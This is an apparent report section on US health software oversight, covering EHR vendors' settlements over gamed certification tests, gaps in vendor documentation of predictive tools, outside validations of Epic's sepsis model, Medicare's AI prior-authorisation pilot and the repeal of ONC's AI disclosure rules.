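Brendan Delaney, who brought the lawsuit, was a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency. He did not work for the vendor, the laboratory or the certifying body. He was due to receive about $30 million, or 19% of the settlement. A reward of that size gives people a strong reason to report problems, which a complaint to a certifying body does not.

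Under the settlement, three founders, including the chief executive, were jointly liable with the company for nearly all of the $155 million. One developer agreed to pay $50,000 and two project managers $15,000 each. The settlement also covered allegations that the company had paid customers to promote its product, so the $155 million was not for false certification alone.

For the next five years, eClinicalWorks also had to let an outside organisation assess its software quality controls and report to the company and the inspector general every six months. The company had to notify customers promptly of safety problems, keep a full list of those problems, give customers updated versions of the software free of charge, and transfer their data to a competitor without penalty if they asked. The lawsuit thus gave an outside assessor regular access to the vendor's internal quality controls, which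 ordinary certification had not provided.

Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017) interpreted the case as a sign that the Justice Department wanted to scrutinise EHR software more closely because health care had come to depend on it so heavily. More cases followed, as the law firm had predicted.

### The later settlements

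The government reached settlements with at least three other EHR vendors that it accused of obtaining certification falsely. The table compares them with the first.

| Vendor | Main allegation | How the case began |
|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks, 2017 | Typed in only the drug codes that the test used | Suit by a technician who had worked for a public health agency |
| Greenway Health, 2019 | Modified the software it showed the tester so that it appeared to use the required medical vocabulary | Government investigation |
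| Practice Fusion, 2020 | Took money from an opioid maker for alerts designed to increase prescriptions; also concealed that its software did not meet certification requirements | Government investigation |
| NextGen Healthcare, 2023 | Used an additional program, built to run the test scripts, that hid missing functions | Suit by two health professionals who had worked with the software |

The government accused Greenway and NextGen of showing the tester software that differed from what their customers used. Random drug codes would not have been enough to stop this. A tester could detect it by taking a copy of the software from a hospital that already used it, or by repeating the test there. Random inspections of certified products in use might have caught it, but ONC had stopped insisting on those in 2017.

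The opioid case is the most relevant to predictive tools. Practice Fusion let a drug company influence the design of an alert that appeared while doctors were treating patients in pain. The alert worked as its designers intended, so it could have passed any test of whether it fired at the right moment and displayed properly. The fault was that its advice served the drug company's interests. ONC later introduced a disclosure form with a field for the source of funding, where a sponsor's payment should appear, but a vendor willing to take such a payment could also have left it out.

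Companies that settle False Claims Act cases generally do not admit liability. The Justice Department noted that its claims against eClinicalWorks were only allegations and that no court had ruled on them. A company may settle a weak case to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, especially when losing could triple the damages. Practice Fusion is an exception because it also resolved a criminal case and admitted to taking the payments.

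These four settlements don't show whether cheating is rare or common among vendors. A case becomes public only if someone notices that the software falls short, suspects that the vendor knew, and is willing to sue or persuade investigators to act. The government then has to decide that the case is worth pursuing. The table leaves out both vendors whose customers never noticed a problem and vendors who passed honestly.

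In both whistleblower suits, the people who sued were in a position to notice problems because they had encountered the software through work outside the vendor. They could compare what it did in daily use with what a certified product should do, which the laboratory could not. A missing drug code is also easy to recognise once someone looks for it. A nurse who sees a false sepsis alert learns much less, because even a good model produces false alarms. She would need records of hundreds of patients to show that the vendor's accuracy figure was too high.

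The False Claims Act also has limited reach. It protects public money, so the government must connect the vendor's falsehood to a claim for payment and show that the falsehood mattered to that claim. This was fairly straightforward when Congress paid doctors to use certified record software. It would be harder to pursue a vendor that overstated the accuracy of one predictive tool in a product that met every other requirement.

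### What certification achieved

Nearly all US hospitals now use certified record software, although much of that adoption is due to the federal payments. Certification's clearer achievement is that software from different vendors can exchange data in a common format.

ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the proposal for HTI-5, gives the history of FHIR, a format that divides a record into small units, such as a patient or a prescription, which other programs can request separately. The standards organisation HL7 published an early version in 2012. ONC's 2015 certification rule required vendors to offer an interface for outside programs but did not prescribe a format. Companies then worked together on a common way to use FHIR, and developers used it to build early apps that let patients see their own records. After Congress called for interfaces that work "without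 special effort", ONC made FHIR compulsory for the relevant certified products, and extended the deadline to the end of 2022 because of the pandemic. Other agencies, including the FDA and the agency that runs Medicare, have since based policies on FHIR.

ONC is describing the results of its own work, and it cannot show how much progress vendors would have made without the rule. But its account is plausible, because each vendor had a commercial reason to make it hard for customers to switch, and a common format is useful only when most vendors adopt it. A requirement that applied to all of them could therefore bring about a change that no single company would have made alone.

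Data exchange is also unusually well suited to certification. A laboratory can send a request and compare the answer with a published standard. After that, every app and hospital that connects to the product tests it again through normal use, and failures are obvious to the people on the other end. Predictive tools have no such everyday check, because a wrong risk score looks the same as a right one and staff may never learn which it was.

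These benefits have to be weighed against the cost to vendors. Gayed argues that a certification criterion requires a vendor to build the feature to a federal specification, get it through testing, document it and maintain it in every later release. ONC has estimated that HTI-5 will save $108.1 million a year from 2027. According to Pennic, those savings are worth about $1.55 billion today at a discount rate of 7%, if they continue indefinitely. That figure covers vendors' compliance and testing costs, but not what a hospital would have to spend to check for itself the features that ONC no longer requires.

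Hospitals and doctors raised this problem when ONC proposed to drop 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, including all 13 on privacy and security. Those 13 included the requirements for audit logs, which eClinicalWorks had allegedly failed to provide. Gayed reports that most commenters opposed removing them. Providers feared that removing them would "shift burden to healthcare providers to verify the existence of the capabilities", and that vendors would drop features to save money. Small and rural providers were the most worried, because they have the least power to negotiate such features into a contract.

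ONC kept all 13, and the final rule removes 14 criteria in total. Most of the rule's changes take effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

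## How complete vendor documentation is

The easiest of the four questions to answer about a vendor's statement is whether it is complete, because a reader needs only the document and a list of what it should contain. The most thorough such check of EHR models, *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022), came before the disclosure rule. It compared Epic's documents for 12 of its models with every item in 15 published reporting guidelines.

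### Twelve model briefs from Epic

To decide what a complete document would contain, the Stanford researchers searched the medical literature in late 2020 for advice on how to report a predictive model, and kept the 15 guidelines that made specific recommendations. These included the model card and guidelines from clinical trials, diagnostic testing and software engineering. Many included the same item in different words, so the researchers merged the duplicates, which left 220 distinct items.

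The guidelines had little in common. Only 12 items appeared in ten or more guidelines, and 77 appeared in just one. The longest guideline covered 86 of the 220 items, so a vendor could have followed it fully and still left out most of the items in the others.

In March 2021 the team collected Epic's "model briefs", documents for users that the team compares to the leaflet in a box of medicine. Epic scores each model from 1 to 3 for how widely its customers have adopted it, and the team studied the briefs for all 12 models that scored 2 or 3. These included the sepsis model, a general index of deterioration, and models that predict falls, readmissions and missed appointments. The sample covers only one vendor's most popular models, and other vendors' documents may be better or worse.

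Two informatics specialists and two clinicians read every brief independently. For each item, they decided whether it applied to the model and, if so, whether the brief reported it. Pairs of reviewers agreed 76% of the time, and a fifth person settled the disagreements. Reviewers decided doubtful cases in Epic's favor, giving credit for describing how a model was tested in a new setting even where the brief only told readers to contact a support representative.

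Despite this leniency, the median brief reported 39% of the items that applied to it, with a range of 31% to 47%. Part of the shortfall was unavoidable, because the guidelines together requested 28 performance measures, many of which overlap. But excluding all performance measures raised the median only to 43%.

### Which facts were missing

All 12 briefs covered the basics: what the model predicted, how clinicians should use it, what data Epic had used, and the model's AUC. The gaps were mostly in information a hospital would need to judge whether the model would work on its own patients.

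| Item | Share of briefs that reported it | What the item tells a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 67% | How many alerts were correct in the vendor's data |
| Sensitivity | 42% | How many real cases the alert caught |
| Testing on outside data | 33% | Whether accuracy held up elsewhere |
| Results by patient group | 33% | Whether the model worked less well for some patients |
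| Specificity | 8% | How often the alert stayed silent for patients without the condition |
| Amount of missing data | 8% | How complete the vendor's records were |
| Confidence intervals or similar | 0% | How far a figure could be off by chance |
| Calibration plot | 0% | Whether, for example, a predicted risk of 20% came true for about 20% of patients |
| Funding and conflicts of interest | 0% | Whether someone with a commercial interest had paid for the work |

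Only one of the 12 briefs reported specificity, which the purchasing committee in the Harbour Sepsis Score example needed to estimate false alarms.

The lack of confidence intervals matters most for rare conditions. If a vendor's test included 20 patients with sepsis and the alert caught 16 of them, the vendor could report a sensitivity of 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. With 2,000 cases and the same sensitivity, the range would shrink to between 78% and 82%. A hospital can't tell these two situations apart if the brief gives only the 80% figure.

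Epic improved its briefs after the researchers shared an early version of the study and discussed it with the company's data scientists. It added confidence intervals, an explanation of how it filled in missing data, and more detail about its algorithms. The 39% figure applies to the briefs at one point in time, nearly four years before the disclosure rule took effect. The rule later covered some of the missing items, such as funding.

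### What vendors published under the rule

One study, the preprint *Electronic Health Record Developer Adherence to Federal AI Risk Transparency Requirements*, has examined the public risk management summaries that vendors published under the rule. It reviewed 35 EHR developers, all of them certified, and describes their reporting as "inconsistent and often incomplete", with large differences in structure and detail. This also reflects on the certifying bodies, which had to review the summaries. However, some of the less detailed summaries may have complied, because the rule left the level of detail to vendors.

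Two of these summaries show how little a reader might learn about a particular tool. Epic's *Predictive DSI Intervention Risk Management Practices* (2025) describes the company's procedures without listing its models or giving any performance figures. It says Epic "may use" several processes for high-risk models, including review by clinical experts, but doesn't specify which models went through which process. Much of the section on fairness and robustness covers software that hospitals can use to test models themselves. Epic is more definite about monitoring, and says that every three or six months it evaluates the models it has developed.

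eClinicalWorks' *Summary of Intervention Risk Management Practices* (2024) is more specific about some steps. The company, which had settled the drug-code case seven years earlier, says that it pilots each predictive tool with selected health care providers before general release. It also keeps a log of hazards for each clinical tool and has clinicians review the output. The document gives no results from the pilots or reviews.

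To address fairness, eClinicalWorks mainly withholds demographic information that a tool does not need, and it tests for bias "when necessary". A model that is not given a patient's race can still treat racial groups differently, because other inputs, such as insurance type, may be correlated with race. A reviewer using a checklist would still have to record that the vendor had addressed fairness.

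The facts about individual tools were in the source attributes, which no published study appears to have scored for completeness. Each hospital controlled access to them, so outsiders could not easily see them. Even clinicians might have had to ask. *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), an ONC information sheet, encourages them to tell their leadership and their EHR developer to "show me the source attributes!" A research team would have needed help from at least one hospital for each vendor it studied. It might also have been unable to publish its evidence, since Lu and colleagues could not release the passages they had scored because of copyright.

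### Medical AI outside the EHR

Researchers have done more work on tools that regulators treat as medical devices, for which some documents are public. For *Availability of Evidence for Predictive Machine Learning Algorithms in Primary Care*, Rakers, van Buchem and colleagues (2024) searched the scientific literature and the US and European device registers and found 43 tools that had been put into use, at least in a trial. They looked for evidence about each tool in journals, technical reports and manufacturers' websites, and wrote to the developers.

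The researchers scored this evidence against a guideline commissioned by the Dutch health ministry, which covers a tool from data preparation to daily use. They gave each requirement two points for complete evidence, one for partial evidence and none if they found nothing, up to a maximum of 48. Most tools met less than half of the requirements. Evidence was most complete for a tool's intended use, at 78% of the available points, and least complete for monitoring after installation, at 2%. Five tools scored only four points, for information about their purpose and the standards they met. The vendors of nine products advertised AI without saying what kind.

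Tools that appeared only in the device registers earned 29% of the possible points, compared with 45% for tools in the scientific literature. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the register-only tools, since the others were in the sample because someone had published a study of them. But 29% is low for products that manufacturers were already allowed to sell.

Evidence for radiology products has also been scarce. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, listed 100 products from 54 vendors. All the products had a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. They found no peer-reviewed studies for 64 of them. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, extended the work to 173 products and to papers published up to March 2023. They separated papers on technical performance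 and diagnostic accuracy from papers on clinical decisions and patients' health. A count of products with "some evidence" would hide this difference, which matters because a tool can read scans accurately without changing anyone's treatment.

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored 14 European radiology products from 13 vendors on how much the vendors disclosed about intended use, development, ethics, technical validation and other subjects. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, even though the companies sell similar products under the same law.

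The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it clears. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study, recorded which facts were available for 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023. The number of patients or samples tested was reported for 47% of devices, an assessment of bias for 9%, and the demographics of study participants for less than 5%. Reporting may have improved since. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* looked at 168 devices from 2024 and found race or ethnicity in 15.5% of summaries and complete figures for sensitivity and specificity in fewer than a fifth.

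FDA reviewers see more than the agency publishes, so a gap in one of these summaries does not mean that they had no evidence. In other cases, nobody has done the study. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for evidence on every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. According to HealthDay, only 2.5% had a link to a registered prospective trial, which collects its data after the study begins. Three studies measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The automated journal search could have missed some papers, but probably not enough to change the overall result. Better forms would not help a buyer find out whether most of these devices improve patients' health.

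### Whether trade secrets explain the gaps

Vendors can argue that some details would help competitors. Lu and colleagues accepted that companies have to protect information such as a model's coefficients (the weights it gives to each input). They also listed 29 items that at least four guidelines requested but half or fewer of Epic's briefs reported, so readers can judge how far secrecy explains the omissions.

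On a generous count, six of the 29 could help someone copy a model:

- access to the data
- enough detail to reproduce the work
- the coefficients
- the method for choosing input variables
- the labelling of the input data
- the labelling of the outcomes.

The other 23 include specificity, results for women and men, the version number and the source of funding. A competitor could not build a sepsis model from any of these, though it might use a poor result in its advertising. The argument is also weaker because Epic later published confidence intervals and even some technical details of its algorithms once researchers asked.

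Barragán-Montero, Huet-Dastarac and colleagues (2026), in *AID-RT*, describe how a group of radiotherapy specialists wrote a model card for their field. The group deliberately kept most vendors out until it had a full draft, so that hospitals and researchers could first decide what they wanted to know. Vendors then asked the group, on grounds of secrecy, to relax some required fields on model architecture and training data. The group made some architecture fields optional but kept other fields compulsory, including key specifications of the training data, such as scan settings. The final card has 198 fields, of which 131 are required.

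Vendors can also say that they give customers more information privately. That is a reasonable objection to the radiology and primary care studies, which relied largely on public material. Rakers and colleagues asked developers for more, but only nine authors and product owners completed their questionnaire. The objection is a weaker defence of Epic's briefs, which Epic wrote for its customers. A hospital could have learned more by asking Epic directly, if its staff knew what to ask. Private disclosure also comes too late for a hospital that is still comparing products, unless vendors share the information before a sale.

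### What a completeness score can show

How complete a document looks depends on the checklist. Epic's sepsis brief contained 71% of the items in a guideline designed for clinicians, 47% of those in the model card and 15% of those in a checklist that engineers use to decide whether a system is ready to run. The scores differ because the brief explained the model's purpose fairly well for doctors but contained little information for engineers about how to keep it running reliably.

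Most scores also give every item equal weight. A vendor gains as much by reporting a version number as by reporting a test at another hospital, which costs far more and gives a buyer far more information. Lu and colleagues warned against reading too much into their overall percentage for this reason. They had no direct way to measure which items help a hospital decide whether to use a model.

Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as an answer. Barragán-Montero and colleagues cite a test in which six people applied two well-known checklists to ten radiotherapy papers and agreed no more often than expected by chance. This was partly because some questions were vague or covered several things at once. A difference of a few points between two vendors' scores could easily come from the reviewers.

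A more basic limit is that reviewers score what a document contains without checking whether it is true. A vendor could score 100% with invented figures, while a careful vendor with an excellent model might score badly because it wrote a poor brief. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, which tested a questionnaire on three medical AI tools, partly addressed this by giving each tool one score for how much the developer disclosed and another for whether the answers gave grounds for trust. A developer who admits to having done no bias testing can do well on the first and badly on the second, but both scores still depend on the developer's answers.

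The questionnaire also scored "don't know", "not able to disclose" and blank answers as zero, though they mean different things to a buyer. A vendor that does not know how its model performs for older patients needs to test it, while one that will not disclose the result may already know it is poor. A hospital can ask which it is before signing a contract, and Lu and colleagues suggest that hospital teams use their items as a checklist from the start of a project.

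## What outside tests of predictive tools found

To check whether a vendor's figures are true and hold elsewhere, someone outside the company has to run the tool on real patients and count how often it is right. Researchers have done this several times for Epic's sepsis model, which *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes as perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

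### The Michigan test of Epic's first model

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the records came from three health systems and covered 2013 to 2015. The model is a fairly simple formula that gives each fact about a patient a fixed weight and adds up the results.

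*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had not used Michigan's patients to build the model. Hundreds of US hospitals already had it when the paper appeared.

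The researchers counted patients as having sepsis if they met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They also counted patients with a sepsis diagnosis code who had two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse, and one failing organ, all within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalisations (7%) involved sepsis.

Because the model keeps recalculating its score, a stay of several days produces hundreds of scores. For each stay, the researchers used only the highest score before sepsis began, or the highest overall if the patient never developed sepsis. This imitates an alert that fires the first time a score passes the threshold.

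The resulting AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). The test included more than 2,500 sepsis cases, so chance cannot explain the gap between this result and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported.

Karandeep Singh's explanation to the University of Michigan was that the two sides defined sepsis differently. This implies that Epic's number was correct under its own definition but not under the one that matters to hospitals. Nobody outside Epic has published a recalculation from its original data, so the claim that the number was correct under Epic's definition still rests partly on trust.

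### Counting the alerts

Michigan Medicine had set the alert to fire at a score of 6. The study reports how many stays triggered an alert and how many sepsis cases the model missed, and subtraction gives the other counts.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alert detected 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Of its 6,971 alerts, 12% were correct (the positive predictive value). It did not fire for 29,775 of the 35,903 patients without sepsis, a specificity of 83%.

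Many of the 843 correct alerts gave doctors no new information. Only 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to respond to 38 alerts to find one patient whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

The 12% figure would also change with the sepsis rate, as it did for the invented Harbour Sepsis Score. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a vendor could truthfully report that 4% of alerts were correct at a hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis, or 25% at one where 15% do.

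In practice, sensitivity and specificity also change between hospitals. Researchers from the University of Michigan and two other universities compared the model's performance across hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A hospital with many sepsis cases therefore may not get the full rise in correct alerts expected from the arithmetic.

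### How one model can have many true figures

The AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests of the first version, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of this spread comes from differences between hospitals, but much of it can also arise within one hospital, from choices the tester makes before calculating anything.

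The definition of sepsis is one such choice. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, tested Epic's second version on 198,494 encounters under three common definitions. The AUC was 0.94 with the definition behind Medicare's quality reporting, 0.89 with Sepsis-3, which researchers generally use, and 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance definition. The patients and the tool's scores were the same each time, but the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

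The Medicare definition produced the best AUC, but a smaller share of alerts were correct under it than under Sepsis-3. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the shares were 6.8% and 11.4%. A vendor could therefore make its tool look better by choosing the definition that gives the best result on the measure it reports.

The choice of patients matters as much. In about two thirds of the Massachusetts encounters, the patient went home after an emergency visit, and very few of these patients had sepsis. A tool can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with a severe infection, and every such pair raises the AUC. The AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, the group a ward nurse works with.

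Timing has an even larger effect. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the first version on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, repeating the calculation with three sets of predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
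| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the top row is higher than Epic's published range, but it credits the model for scores that rose after the patient already had sepsis. In the bottom row, the model ranks patients slightly less accurately than random guessing would.

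Kamran and colleagues counted four kinds of orders as signs that doctors suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate, a blood test that helps show how ill a patient is. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer leaks into the data the model uses to predict it.

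Some of the drop occurred because hospitals know less about a patient early in a stay. To separate this effect from reliance on doctors' suspicions, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used facts such as vital signs and age. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 on the earlier predictions, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger fall suggests that Epic's model was relying on doctors' suspicions.

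A doctor may order a lactate test as a precaution, so an alert an hour later could still help. But when the researchers counted only antibiotics and fluids as signs of treatment, the AUC was still just 0.55. Their study covers a single medical centre, but its central finding about the first version is hard to dismiss.

In a second hospital system, sensitivity depended heavily on the time window. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The alert fired in 2,253 of the 5,433 visits that involved sepsis, or 41%. When the researchers counted only alerts within a six-hour window for sepsis, sensitivity was 14.7%.

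Testers also have to decide whether to score by patient or by individual prediction. When they score by patient, a model succeeds if any of its predictions passes the threshold before sepsis begins, however early. Wong and colleagues scored Epic's second version both ways. At Oregon Health & Science University, a quarter of the successful warnings came more than 81 hours before sepsis began. A nurse who checks a patient after such an early warning and finds nothing wrong may not remember it three days later.

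Wong and colleagues instead checked whether sepsis followed each high score within four hours, and it did for only 2% to 4% of them. Staff at the four health systems would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores to find one case. Lichtner describes another method, common in research, that uses a single prediction made at a set time before onset. Hospitals can't use a model that way because they don't know in advance when sepsis will begin.

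### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic's main defence is that hospitals have to adjust a model before relying on it. Its *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* states that predictive models "require analysis and tuning to work properly in your clinical context". The company had given hospitals a program to measure how well the sepsis model worked on their own patients. Epic also says that clinicians can see which factors contribute to a score, and that two customers, Prisma and North Oaks, reduced deaths from sepsis using its tools.

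Changing the alert threshold can make a large difference to how many alerts are correct. Aquino, writing in *CAP Today*, cites an Epic report in which the positive predictive value was 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%. But raising the threshold also means missing more patients.

The defence does not account for the Michigan result, because changing the threshold cannot change the AUC. Kamran and colleagues also point out that Michigan's setting of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

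The reports of fewer deaths deserve more weight, because the alert is meant to save lives. They are hard to interpret, though, since a hospital that installs a sepsis alert often trains its staff and changes its treatment routines at the same time. Kamran and colleagues cite another evaluation in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner.

Epic's later redesign was a better response. The second version combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it further on its own records. Epic also trained it using the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis instead of one based on billing codes. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems, all of which had trained it on local data. To compare the sites, they set each one's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

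| Health system | Sepsis rate in the test | AUC | Threshold | Alerts that were correct | Median warning before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

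Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version. Michigan came in just below that range and two of the other sites above it, so the results largely supported Epic's claim. The second version also outperformed the first at every site and threshold. On the same patients, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. Andrew Wong and Singh had both worked on the critical 2021 study, so it is hard to dismiss the new result as biased toward Epic.

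The improvement also held when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures, a test the first version had failed. In that test, the AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site.

But the table also shows that a hospital could infer little from Epic's AUC. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among MetroHealth's patients. A hospital like Michigan that copied MetroHealth's threshold would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. Even at the best site, about three in four alerts were false.

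The 60% figure also excludes some of the hospital's sepsis cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count was not yet available, and they left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases, so the alert gave advance warning of about 42% of the hospital's cases. Leaving those patients out is defensible, since no model can do much with an hour of data, but a purchasing committee would want to know that they were excluded.

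The Massachusetts researchers were similarly positive about the second version, with reservations. They ran it for nearly six months, hiding the scores so that staff could not react to them. At the balanced threshold under Sepsis-3, it caught 82% of cases, a median of 3.4 hours ahead, and staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients to find one with sepsis. Counting only scores before the first antibiotic or blood culture order did not change the AUC, but counting only those before the first lactate order reduced it from 0.89 to 0.75. Leakage may remain a problem in some hospitals.

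An alert that comes before the formal onset of sepsis may still come late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and suggested when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Clinicians reading cases in a sepsis survey probably suspect it sooner than doctors on a busy ward do. Still, a model trained to predict the Sepsis-3 time is predicting a moment by which many clinicians think treatment should already have begun.

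### Simulated orders in installed software

Outsiders can also test software after a hospital has installed and adjusted it. The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that represents employers who buy health insurance, runs such a test for medication orders. Hospital staff enter prescriptions for fictitious patients into their own system and record whether it warns them. The orders resemble real ones that injured or killed patients.

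*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed the results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 54% in 2009 to 66% in 2018. By 2018, systems responded correctly to 86% of orders in the basic categories, such as orders for a drug the patient was allergic to. In the advanced categories, which include drugs that are unsafe given a patient's laboratory results, they did so for 46% of orders.

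By then nearly all hospitals had certified software, so certified software could still miss about a third of these dangerous orders. Scores also varied widely between hospitals, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points in 2018. Hospitals that used certain vendors' products did better on average, but hospitals with the same product may not get the same protection, because each one decides which warnings to turn on. Many turn some off because staff complain about interruptions.

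These checks mostly follow written rules, so unlike with a sepsis model, a tester knows in advance when a warning should appear. A weakness of the medication test is that the hospital's own staff run it and report the result. But it measures what doctors at that hospital actually see, which vendor figures and laboratory demonstrations can't do.

### Medicare checks its AI vendors

A hospital that buys a sepsis alert has limited power over a company the size of Epic. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has more power over its own suppliers. In January 2026 it launched a pilot in six states called WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model. Doctors there who want assurance that Medicare will pay for any of 13 services need advance approval, known as prior authorisation. Six private companies evaluate the requests with the help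 of AI, and a human clinician must review every denial.

EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records of the programme in March 2026. It published about 1,000 pages in September, and on 27 October it released over 800 more, as Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, announced. The October records include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes what the agency had found:

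- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although its agreement allowed three days for an initial decision
- Zyter, in Arizona, had not sent any decision letters to doctors or patients
- Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and its pattern of denials made CMS question whether it was following the programme's guidance
- Innovaccer, in Ohio, had not opened its online portal by 5 February, a deadline that CMS had already extended by a month.

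CMS demanded a plan from Innovaccer to correct the problem and threatened to withhold payment. Genzeon accepted "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and "did not affect the clinical review process". CMS could confirm a missed deadline from its own records, but somebody would have to reread a sample of Zyter's decisions to verify the company's statement.

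EFF's September records show that about a month before the launch, at least one vendor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software lacked some functions and was not fully tested. The company planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, and CMS still went ahead on schedule.

The records are less clear about whether the companies made the right decisions, because a count of denials doesn't show how many were mistakes. Two of them denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. EFF reads these figures as support for complaints that denials are unusually frequent. However, CMS chose the 13 services because it suspected waste or fraud, so it presumably expected many denials.

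Mistakes are worth looking for because the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when it does not pay for a service. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. CMS also reduces payments to companies with low quality scores, but only by 5% to 10%, according to the reporting guide EFF obtained.

EFF had also asked for any tests of the companies' AI for accuracy, bias or invented information. After the September release, EFF still described the systems as largely unknown. CMS could find most of the faults described in the CMS letters from dates, complaints and missing documents, without examining a model. It had identified the faults within three months of the launch, but the public could not read the letters until late October, after EFF had gone to court.

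## Who used the disclosures and why the rule was repealed

In December 2025, a year after the deadline for vendors to adopt the AI disclosure requirements, ONC proposed to abolish them, partly because it had no evidence that anyone used the information. ONC released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. The disclosure requirements end on 28 December, according to Nonalgorithmic.

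### What the repeal removes

Pennic lists the provisions that the final rule deletes. They contain:

- the source attributes themselves
- users' access to the entries and their ability to change them
- the vendor's duty to manage the risks of its predictive tools
- the vendor's duty to keep its entries and risk practices up to date.

The deletion appears to cover rule-based tools as well. ONC's certification guide shows that both lists of attributes are in one paragraph of the regulation, and Pennic reports that the whole paragraph will be deleted. The 13 attributes for rule-based tools would disappear along with the 31 for predictive ones. Certified software has had to show the source of rule-based advice since 2012, so the repeal would remove more than the 2024 rule added. The older criterion would not restore that requirement, because it expired in January 2025, when the new one replaced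 it.

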